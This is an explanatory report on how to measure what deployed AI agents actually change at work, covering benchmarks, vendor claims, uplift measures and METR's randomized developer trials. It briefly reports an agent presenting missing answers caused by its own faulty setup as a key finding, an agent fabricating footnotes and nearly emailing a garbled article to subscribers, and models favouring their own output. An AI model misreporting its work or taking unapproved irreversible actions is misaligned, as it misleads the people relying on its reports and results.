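# Measuring the Real-World Effects of Deployed AI Agents

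## Why test scores and company claims do not show what an agent does in use

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text). It carries out tasks in several steps, using tools or talking to people, without a person approving each step. An AI assistant only suggests text or code, and a person accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion. By 2026 companies were using agents to write software, answer customers and interview job applicants. Deployment means ordinary use like this, with real customers and consequences.

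Most published statements about how well agents work come from benchmarks or from the companies that sell the agents. A benchmark scores an agent on a fixed set of tasks to measure what it can do under test conditions. But buyers, regulators and employees usually want to know what changed once people began to use the agent.

### Basic terms

A firm might give its support desk an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, issues refunds up to a limit and passes whatever it cannot settle to the staff. To learn what the agent has changed, the firm would have to compare this month with the same month with the same customers and staff but no agent. Statisticians call that unobserved month the counterfactual. The difference between what happened and the counterfactual is the treatment effect.

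Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the month happened only once. The firm has to estimate it from something else, such as an earlier month, a second support desk or a group of customers who never used the agent. The estimate will be wrong if the substitute differs in ways that affect the result, an error called a selection effect. For example, if supervisors send the agent password resets and keep disputed charges for the staff, the agent will look fast regardless of its quality.

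Chance also distorts results. Suppose the firm estimates that the agent cut staff time per enquiry by 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 18%. The interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and the method used to calculate it would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The firm may therefore have saved a good deal of time or none.

### What a benchmark leaves out

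Benchmark designers want tests they can run quickly and repeat for every new model. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, argued in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that this limits them to clean, closed tasks that a computer can grade. Ho's example was GDPval, for which hundreds of experts helped OpenAI build realistic tasks from jobs across the US economy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon matched the experts' results, yet the economic effects of AI stayed small. Slow adoption could also explain this, since firms can take years to reorganize around a tool that works.

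Ho got more direct evidence by trying to hand over three of his own tasks. One was to copy a finished article onto two websites, about two hours of dull work for a person. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, transferred the main text to the newsletter site and then made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. In another task, Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, around forty comments in all, Ho decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch. Newer models have since overtaken both systems, so these failures are poor evidence about current agents, but the forty comments are still a good example of work that a benchmark score doesn't measure.

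When a support agent leaves a case half-finished, the employee who takes over has to read the exchange, find out what the agent promised and perhaps reverse a refund. The inputs are also messier than in tests, because customers leave out order numbers and the written refund policy may not match what the staff do.

Training can widen the gap between an agent's test scores and its performance in use. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check success. Models therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to grade. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.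 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

Some benchmarks come closer to real work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects on which human evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a share of 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared and 15.8% for the later Claude Fable 5. This sixfold rise is progress, but a client would still have turned down most of the work. In a February 2026 report summarized in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham took a similar view of benchmarks that aim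 to track economic value. They expected progress on these benchmarks to go together with economic usefulness, but considered the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation.

### Two models with nearly the same score

Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it as a basket of more than 40 benchmarks. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, roughly tied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On these tasks the two leaders were not close, with GPT-6.2 Astra averaging 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task,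 although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let an agent alone judge whether it has finished.

In an earlier round in October, Epoch had six models each attempt 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each satisfied an average of 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. The two models tied at work even though GPT-6 Astra was then three points ahead on the index. In November, a tie on the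 index went with a wide difference at work.

A single index can hide differences in performance between kinds of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split one index by subject and found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering. A firm that wants an agent to write code and a firm that wants one to check calculations could reasonably choose different models.

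A score of 65% does not mean that the agent saves 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have earned their points on the easier items, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the outputs if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under study. A reader who did not check the setup could have accepted that conclusion.

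Epoch's test also has weaknesses. Each model attempted 11 tasks once each, so a single lucky or unlucky run can move its average by several points, and the exact size of a difference deserves little weight. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. This is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but it selects for tasks that models still fail, which partly explains why no model met the standard. Finally, the test graded only what models produced alone. It did not measure whether an employee who starts from a draft that scored 65% would finish sooner or later than without it.

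### What a seller's claim is made of

Suppose the seller of the support agent advertises that it "resolves half of all enquiries and saves 5,000 staff minutes a week". The figures are invented, but the calculation is common. The desk receives 1,000 enquiries a week. An employee takes 4 minutes on each of the 600 simple enquiries and 19 minutes on each of the 400 difficult ones. The total is 10,000 minutes, an average of 10 minutes per enquiry. The agent closes 500 enquiries, and the seller multiplies 500 by the 10-minute average to get 5,000 minutes saved.

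But all 500 were simple, and without the agent the staff would have spent 4 minutes on each, or 2,000 minutes in total. Suppose also that 100 of these customers come back because the answer was wrong, and that each repair takes 8 minutes because an employee must first read what the agent wrote. The repairs take 800 minutes, so the desk saves 1,200 minutes a week, or 12% of its working time, rather than the 50% the advertisement implied. The firm still has to subtract the license fee and the hours someone spends supervising the agent.

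The seller's counts were accurate, but it reached the larger number by using the average enquiry as its comparison instead of the enquiries the agent actually took. It also measured success by enquiries closed, which rises even when customers give up, and it left out the repairs.

The choice of customer matters as much, because a seller with 50 customers will probably write about the one with the best result. If the agent had no effect and each customer's handling time varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10%, the best of the 50 would still show an improvement of about 22% on average.

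Even a carefully worded claim can leave out what a buyer needs to know. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces "significant efficiency gains in real knowledge-work tasks". The evidence presented with that claim comes from simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, where Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The comparison is useful to a customer choosing between those two models, but it doesn't include an employee doing the same tasks or the time needed to find and correct inadequate work.

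### Expectations and measured results

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, February 2026) compares expectations for AI tools with later measurements in three areas. The main software example is a randomized trial by METR, in which experienced developers expected AI tools to cut their time by 24% but took 19% longer with them. Lobentanzer also cites a trial on a short, self-contained programming task in which participants underestimated their gain, so people do not always overestimate the benefit.

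There is more evidence on clinical notes. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the physician's note. Microsoft advertised its scribe, DAX Copilot, with "5 minutes saved per clinician per encounter on average". Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested DAX and a competitor, Nabla, in a randomized trial with 238 physicians. Nabla reduced the time spent in notes by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX reduced it by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. DAX may still have had an effect, and the two intervals overlap widely, so the trial is only weak evidence that Nabla is the better product. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which makes both average reductions smaller.

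Two studies without randomization also found savings of less than a minute. In a comparison of DAX users with matched colleagues, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. In a before-and-after study of another scribe, Abridge, time per note fell by 57 seconds. Microsoft's figure of five minutes saved is hard to interpret against a baseline of 5.3 minutes, because it would remove nearly all the documentation time. The company was probably counting something broader than time in the note. Lobentanzer lists such mismatches among the main causes of disappointment, along with partial adoption and the work of checking output.

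The third area is decision support, where the measure is accuracy. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospitals of patients who may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer had reported a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above one without it, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Outside researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations, and at a working alert threshold the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. IBM had publicized rates of agreement between Watson for Oncology and a panel of specialists as high as 96% for lung cancer. A Korean study found 48.9% agreement for colon cancer under a strict definition. The two figures cover different cancers in different hospitals, so at most part of the gap can count as overstatement.

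The review supports the modest conclusion that buyers should not base their plans on forecasts or advertised figures. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because the scribes and most of the coding tools are assistants, the sepsis model is a statistical predictor, and Watson's 96% dates from 2017. Much of the software evidence concerns models from early 2025 or before, which current systems far surpass. Lobentanzer, the sole author, gives no rule for selecting studies and recommends a planning framework that Lobentanzer designed. Because the cases were chosen to illustrate a gap between expectations and results, the review cannot establish how often expectations prove right.

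### Questions for any claim about a deployed agent

- Compared with what? A useful answer describes the same work without the agent and explains how the measurers estimated it. An older version of the product is a different comparison.
- For whom? Averages can conceal large differences. In the Korean study, Watson's agreement with specialists fell to about 20% for patients aged 70 and older.
- On which outcome? Among the DAX users whose documentation time fell, time spent on records after hours went up, so a claim that reported only the first number would have misled.
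- Over what period? During the eight weeks of the Abridge study, the share of physicians using the scribe rose from 15% to 50%, but the share of notes written with it reached only 15%. A result from such weeks describes a tool that people are still learning to use. Developers may also replace the underlying model before a longer study ends.
- Who measured it? The answer should cover who paid for the work and who decided which cases to leave out, and whether anyone without a stake in the result can inspect the records.

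## Choosing the outcome to measure

The choice of outcome can determine a study's conclusion before any data are collected. For the same week at the support desk in the earlier example, a firm that counts closed enquiries would report that the agent did half the work, and a firm that counts staff time would report a saving of 12%. A third firm might track the average time an employee spends on an enquiry. With employees no longer handling the 500 simple enquiries, that average would rise from 10 minutes to 16, excluding repairs, and the agent would appear to have slowed employees down.

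### Activity

Activity means the traces that work leaves in a computer system. In software, these include lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (changes submitted for review before they join a project). They also include tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Computers log all of this automatically, so activity is usually the first thing a firm has data on.

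A count of AI use is also easy to inflate. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how Amazon employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard of AI use. Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026. In October, Terk Terkowitz, a senior Amazon engineer, called token and line counts "deeply flawed" measures of productivity but still thought they correlated well with the outputs that matter. Terkowitz suggested that managers compare their heaviest and lightest AI users. This comparison may help a manager learn why someone avoids the tools, but it cannot show how the tools affect productivity, because the heaviest users may already have been the most productive.

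Activity can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. *EngThrive* (2026) reports that pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020. If the company had introduced a coding agent that March, people would have credited the agent with the increase. Even a rise that clearly comes from AI can be hard to interpret, because more code doesn't necessarily mean more finished projects. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organization that went from about 4 million lines of AI-written code a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. An interviewee there had no way to put a monetary value on the code.

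Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to estimate how much research output rises when AI increases the amount of code written. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helped only with coding. Under these assumptions, research output in a standard economic model rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. The result barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other research work.

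The estimated gain in research output depends much more on whether a line of code is still worth as much as before. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Kwa's rough central figure is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to about 2 times. Kwa settled on a gain of roughly 2.5 times, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the modeling. The eightfold rise in activity therefore points to a real but far smaller rise in value, and estimating that rise requires assumptions from outside the activity data.

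### Speed

Firms record speed with time-tracking software or from timestamps for when a task opens and closes. The most common mistake is to assume that the whole job speeds up as much as the task does. *EngThrive* cites research in which AI assistants cut the time for certain coding tasks by up to 56%, and other research showing that developers spend only about 15% of their day writing new code. Together, these figures imply a saving of at most about 8% of the day.

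Agents make time spent harder to measure because one person can run several at once. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded. METR compared this estimate with the time the staff spent. It counted each ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message, and counted it only once if several agents were running.

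The ratios ran from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once, averaging more than two main ones. METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because staff used the agent where they expected it to help and the model's time estimates were usually longer than the staff's own estimates for the same work. The ratios also exclude the rest of the day. Someone who gets a fourfold saving for four hours and then sits in meetings for four has a ratio of 2.5 over the whole day. Timing people on one task at a time can understate the gain, because it misses what they gain by directing a second agent while the first one works.

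### Finished output

Merged pull requests, closed tickets and resolved enquiries are closer to what a firm wants, but someone has to define "finished". Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes a "hard" resolution, in which the customer usually confirms that the problem is solved, from a "soft" one, in which the customer leaves without asking for more help. The soft definition counts customers who gave up along with those who were satisfied.

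The resolution rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Intercom calculates the rate for Fin, its support agent, by dividing the conversations Fin resolved by those in which it was "involved". The company changed the denominator to exclude conversations in which Fin was active but never had an opportunity to answer. If Fin is active in 800 of 1,000 conversations, has no chance to answer in 200 of those 800, and resolves 300, its resolution rate is 37.5% under the old definition and 50% under the new one, with no change in the agent. The new definition is a reasonable way to judge the agent's answers, but a buyer who wants to know how much work the agent takes off support staff should use the share of all conversations resolved, which is 30% under either definition.

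### Quality

To measure quality, evaluators usually have people grade a random sample of finished work without telling them who or what produced it. Software teams also have records that take less effort to use. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends the change failure rate (the share of changes that cause a fault in service), the time to recover from a fault, and how often people correct the agent's work.

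Code quality can fall while activity rises. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) estimated how software projects changed after adopting coding agents. In projects new to AI tools, monthly commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 18%, and a complexity score, which measures how hard the code is to follow, rose by 35%. In projects that had already used AI tools, the changes in commits and lines added were too small to distinguish from chance, but the complexity score rose by 43%. A study that counted only commits would have reported a gain for the first group and no clear change for the second. The code checker can flag suspicious patterns, but it cannot determine whether the program does what its users need.

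An error rate can also fall without any drop in the number of errors. If a team's 100 monthly changes cause 10 faults and an agent adds 100 trivial changes that cause none, the failure rate halves, but users encounter as many faults as before.

### Value, cost and harm

Value is what the employer or customer would pay for the result. In a few jobs it can be measured directly from sales or profit, although these also depend on prices, competitors and colleagues. In other jobs researchers often have to ask people, and the wording of the question affects the answers. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in value but 3 times in speed.

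The cost of using an agent includes the bill for the model, which can be large. Osmonbekov cites an *Axios* report that an unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in one month after failing to limit its employees' use. The cost also includes failed attempts and the time employees spend checking the output. If each attempt costs $2, an employee spends $6 worth of time checking it, and half of the attempts are unusable, each usable result costs $16 on average.

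Some of the burden falls on people who never used the agent, which economists call a spillover. Interviewees in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described developers who produced code quickly and left others to review and maintain it.

Harm needs a separate measure because averages hide it. A support agent might send a refund to the wrong person or reveal another customer's address while every other measure improves. Firms learn of such events from complaints, audits and security reviews, so a low count may only mean that nobody looked. Small studies can also miss rare events. If an agent causes a serious error in one enquiry per thousand, there is a 61% chance that a test on 500 enquiries will include no such errors.

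### Three measures of uplift

Uplift is the factor or percentage by which AI raises a person's speed or the value of their work. The two can differ widely because people change what they do once some tasks become cheaper. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) separates three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks takes the tasks a person did before AI was available and divides the time they took without AI by the time they take with it.
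- Uplift in value divides the value of what the person produces with AI by the value of what they produced without it, in the same working time.
- Uplift on new tasks takes the tasks the person chooses now that AI is available and divides the time they would take without AI by the time they take with it.

METR's example is a software engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. Without AI, the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests.

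The old tasks took 8 hours without AI and would take 4 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 6 hours with it, an uplift of 33% (8/6). The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would take 4 × 1 + 8 × 1 = 12 hours without it, an uplift of 50% (12/8). The uplift in value depends on how well pull requests can replace documents. METR supposes that a day's value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, in which case value rises from √(4 × 4) to √(4 × 8), or by 41%.

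This order follows from the engineer's choices. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and produced a third more of everything, but chose a different mix. The new mix must be worth at least as much as that larger amount of the old one, so value rose by at least 33%. Without AI, the engineer could have produced two thirds of the new mix in eight hours, but chose to produce four documents and four pull requests. The old day's output was therefore worth at least two thirds of the new day's, so value rose by at most 50%.

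The argument needs several assumptions, which *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out mathematically. It assumes that a person divides a fixed amount of time to get the most value from it, that their aims stay the same when they start using AI, and that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value. The person must also know how much AI helps with each task, which the developers in METR's early-2025 trial did not. If the engineer in the example wrongly believed that AI helped with documents, they might write six documents and four pull requests. The uplift on new tasks would then be 10/8, or 25%, below the 33% on old tasks. METR also warns that people may use AI heavily now to learn it, and that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks.

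Careful researchers could report different uplifts for the same engineer, and the gap between the measures widens as the speedup grows. In METR's harder case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document always takes one. Under the same value formula, the engineer splits the eight-hour day evenly between the two, with or without AI. The output is four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with it. The tasks done without AI would take 4.8 hours with it instead of 8, an uplift of 67%. The tasks done with AI would take 24 hours without it, an uplift of 200%. Value rises from √3.2 to √16, or by 124%.

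### Tasks done only because AI made them cheap

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if it adds little value and a person does it only because AI has made it easy. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps once Claude Code could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would previously have taken months, but the author had built almost none before, which is evidence that the apps were worth little compared with that effort. For such tasks, the uplift on new tasks can exceed the uplift in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

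*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. Measured by how long the work would have taken without ChatGPT, the researcher now does 16 hours of work in an 8-hour day. Cunningham compares this to a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who then spends 1% of their income on gold gets an amount that would once have cost their whole income, but they are nowhere near twice as rich.

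In METR's transcript analysis, one staff member looked back at eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. These made up about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. This is one person's judgment about one month, but it shows why a large ratio from an agent's logs should not be used directly in a business plan. The logs include tasks that people took on only because they had the agent, so a task list written before the agent was deployed is closer to the work they did without it.

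### An estimate from chat transcripts

The same distinction applies to a widely cited estimate for the whole US economy. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without Claude and how long it took with Claude. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%. They matched the conversations to O\*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and calculated that 2025 models could add 1.8% a year to labor productivity growth if the whole economy adopted them over ten years.

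In METR's restatement of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of O\*NET tasks, weighted by wages. An 80% time saving means a task takes a fifth of the time, a speedup of 5. Using Hulten's theorem, METR multiplies the share by the logarithm of the speedup. The result, 0.11 × ln(5), is about 0.177, which METR gives as roughly 17%. Spread over ten years, this matches Anthropic's annual figure.

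For changes this large, the formula is accurate only if people keep spending the same share of their time on the tasks that AI speeds up. Cunningham calculated that a fivefold speedup on 10% of someone's time raises output by 17.5% if that share stays constant, by 8.7% if all tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and by 400% if the faster task can replace all the others.

METR thinks the 11% estimate is probably too high, although one might expect it to be too low because it comes from the mix of work before AI. The reason is that an O\*NET task is really a large group of tasks. Suppose an employee spends ten hours a week on documents, one hour on short memos and nine on reports that require interviews. AI makes the memos five times faster to write and does nothing for the reports. The employee then writes five times as many memos, so documents still take ten hours a week. Every chat in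 the log shows a fivefold speedup, which the method would apply to all ten hours. But with AI, the original set of documents would take 9.2 hours instead of ten, an uplift of about 9%. More generally, METR argues that if people shift far enough toward the tasks where AI saves the most time, the logs can show any speedup even when the gain in value is arbitrarily small.

This shifting makes the estimate unreliable, but METR has not measured how much of it takes place and so cannot correct the number. Anthropic acknowledged that the conversations do not record how long people spent checking or repairing the output, and that people probably bring Claude tasks they expect it to be useful for. Claude's time estimates are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, they had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates.

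Two months later, Anthropic revised the calculation in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), multiplying each time saving by the rate at which Claude appeared to succeed. The estimated gain fell from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year for the chat product, and to 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Assuming that the work AI does not speed up holds back the rest lowers these estimates further, to 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. These corrections do not answer METR's objection, because they still treat each O\*NET task as a single unit.

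With a new sample of a million conversations, Appel and colleagues had to decide how many times a task must appear before it counts. They chose a cutoff of 200 because it reproduced the earlier report's figure of 1.8 points. A cutoff of 15 would have given about 5 points. They disclosed this in a footnote, but because they chose the cutoff to match the earlier figure, the agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

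### Writing the plan before seeing the data

A firm can avoid most of these traps by deciding in advance what it will count. It should name one main outcome. If it tests seven unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and the agent affects none of them, there is a 30% chance that at least one result will look like a real effect. The firm should also measure quality, and set a limit beyond which worse quality cancels the gain in the main outcome. Finally, it should measure harm and list the events that count as harm.

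For the support desk, the main outcome could be total staff minutes per enquiry received, including time spent supervising the agent and fixing its mistakes. The quality check could be the share of customers who write again about the same problem within 14 days. The harm outcome could be refunds to the wrong person and disclosures of private data. The firm would look for these by auditing a random sample instead of waiting for complaints.

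The plan must also fix the unit the firm will compare. Comparing single tasks gives the most data, but supervisors can steer easy ones to the agent. Comparing workers captures changes in how each person spends the day but misses the effect on the colleague who reviews the extra output, which comparing teams includes. Comparing whole firms shows effects on customers and sales, but a study would need many firms to separate the agent's effect from chance. The support desk should compare teams, since the agent changes which enquiries each person handles.

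The measurement period should start after staff have had time to learn the tool and end on a date set beforehand, so that nobody can stop the study when the results look good. The firm should also write down what it will do if the developer replaces the underlying model partway through.

Finally, the firm should register the plan by depositing a dated copy somewhere the firm cannot secretly change it. Academic researchers use public registries such as the Open Science Framework, and a firm that wants to keep its plans private can give a copy to an outside auditor. The copy should include the exact definitions, the cases to exclude and the calculation. The firm may still report results it did not plan for if it labels them as unplanned. Registration lets a reader compare the outcomes a firm promised with those it published, and ask about any that are missing. It does not fix a poor choice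 of outcome, since a firm could register token counts and report them faithfully.

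## Randomizing which tasks or workers get AI

Once a firm has chosen its outcome, it needs to compare work done with AI to similar work done without it. The most reliable way to make the two sets of work similar is to choose at random where people use the AI. Suppose the support desk gives its employees an assistant that drafts replies. They use it for all 600 simple enquiries and none of the 400 difficult ones, and it has no effect on how long anything takes. Enquiries with the assistant would average 4 minutes and the others 19, so the assistant would appear to cut handling time by 79%. If employees flipped a coin for each enquiry instead, each group would contain about 300 simple and 200 difficult enquiries, and both would average about 10 minutes.

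A firm that had recorded each enquiry's difficulty could avoid this error without a coin flip, by comparing simple enquiries only with other simple ones. But it could not correct for anything it hadn't recorded, such as how angry the customer was. A coin flip balances those things too, apart from differences due to chance, and statisticians can calculate the likely size of those differences. With 1,000 enquiries, the two averages would differ by less than about 0.9 minutes in 95 of 100 repetitions, but with 20 enquiries they could easily differ by 6 minutes.

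A confidence interval accounts for this kind of bad luck, but not for tasks and people that were never randomized or that dropped out afterward. These omissions and dropouts have become a serious problem for trials of AI at work. How serious the problem is depends on whether researchers randomize single tasks, randomize which workers get access to a tool, or give everyone the same task and randomize the tool.

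### Randomizing tasks

METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 developers of large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were already defined, developers could not appear more productive with AI by splitting their work into smaller pieces. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks,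 they could not use generative AI.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid $150 an hour. Developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. They usually recorded their screens, so METR could check whether they had followed the assignment.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with 34 economists predicting savings of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. Because the interval comes close to zero, the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but it is much stronger evidence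 that AI did not save them 20% of their time.

The 19% slowdown comes from working times reported by the same developers who believed AI had made them faster. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take were also fairly good, with a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. In the recordings that METR labelled, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why slower work felt faster to them.

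The trial also shows how chance can distort a small sample. In a simple comparison of averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. But the coin had assigned slightly harder tasks to AI, judging by the developers' forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%. The adjustment is legitimate because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced them. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with other estimation methods.

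The researchers then examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, the size of the projects, and the AI's unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The same tools might have saved a lot of time in a small new project or in code that a developer had never seen. The slowdown is now a historical result, since later models far surpass the ones tested. The gap between developers' beliefs about the effect of AI and its measured effect is more likely to last, because newer models don't make it any easier for developers to see how long a task would have taken without AI.

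### How the follow-up trial lost its comparison

METR began a similar trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects contributed more than 800 tasks in total. Six months later, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) called the results an unreliable signal of AI tools' effect on developers. METR (2026) gave separate estimates for returning and new developers. A negative estimate means that tasks took less time when AI was allowed.

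| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The estimates would be hard to interpret even if they were more precise, because the developers had started to avoid working without AI.

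Some developers would not take part, and a growing share said they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks of their own choosing. The trial therefore lacked the developers who expected the most from AI. If they also gain the most from it, the measured saving is too small.

Others joined but held tasks back. In METR's surveys, between 30% and 50% of developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, though the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Withholding such tasks also makes the measured saving too small, and the error can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand, and AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four. Over all ten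 tasks, AI saves 23% of the time. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving will be 5%.

Lower pay probably made both problems worse, and to that extent it also reduced the measured saving. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, so developers had less reason to put up with working without their AI tools. The cut may have changed the sample in other ways, for example by putting off developers who earn more elsewhere, and nobody knows whether that would raise or lower the measured saving.

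After the coin flip, developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones would understate how long work takes without AI. Suppose four tasks would take 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours without AI, and half as long with it. The average is 4 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If developers without AI abandon every 10-hour task, their average falls to 2 hours and AI appears to save no time. Adjusting for the forecast length of each task, as in the early-2025 trial, would remove part of this error, but would not help with tasks that developers abandoned because they turned out harder than expected.

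Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. If a developer spends 15 minutes instructing and checking an agent that runs for an hour, but reports the full hour, AI looks slower than it was. AI looks faster than it was if the developer forgets to count the minutes spent switching back to check on the agent.

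Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in the number of tests they wrote. Comparing only completion times misses the benefit of extra tests and would also miss any harm from worse code. Others chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents, in which case the time saved may exceed the value gained.

METR considers the refusals and the withheld tasks the most serious of these problems, and concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speedup. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with most. The early-2025 developers were wrong about whether AI helped them at all. They could still have been right about where it helped most, and a person could hardly miss the difference between a task taking 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. After talking to participants,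 METR also thought it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but described its data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

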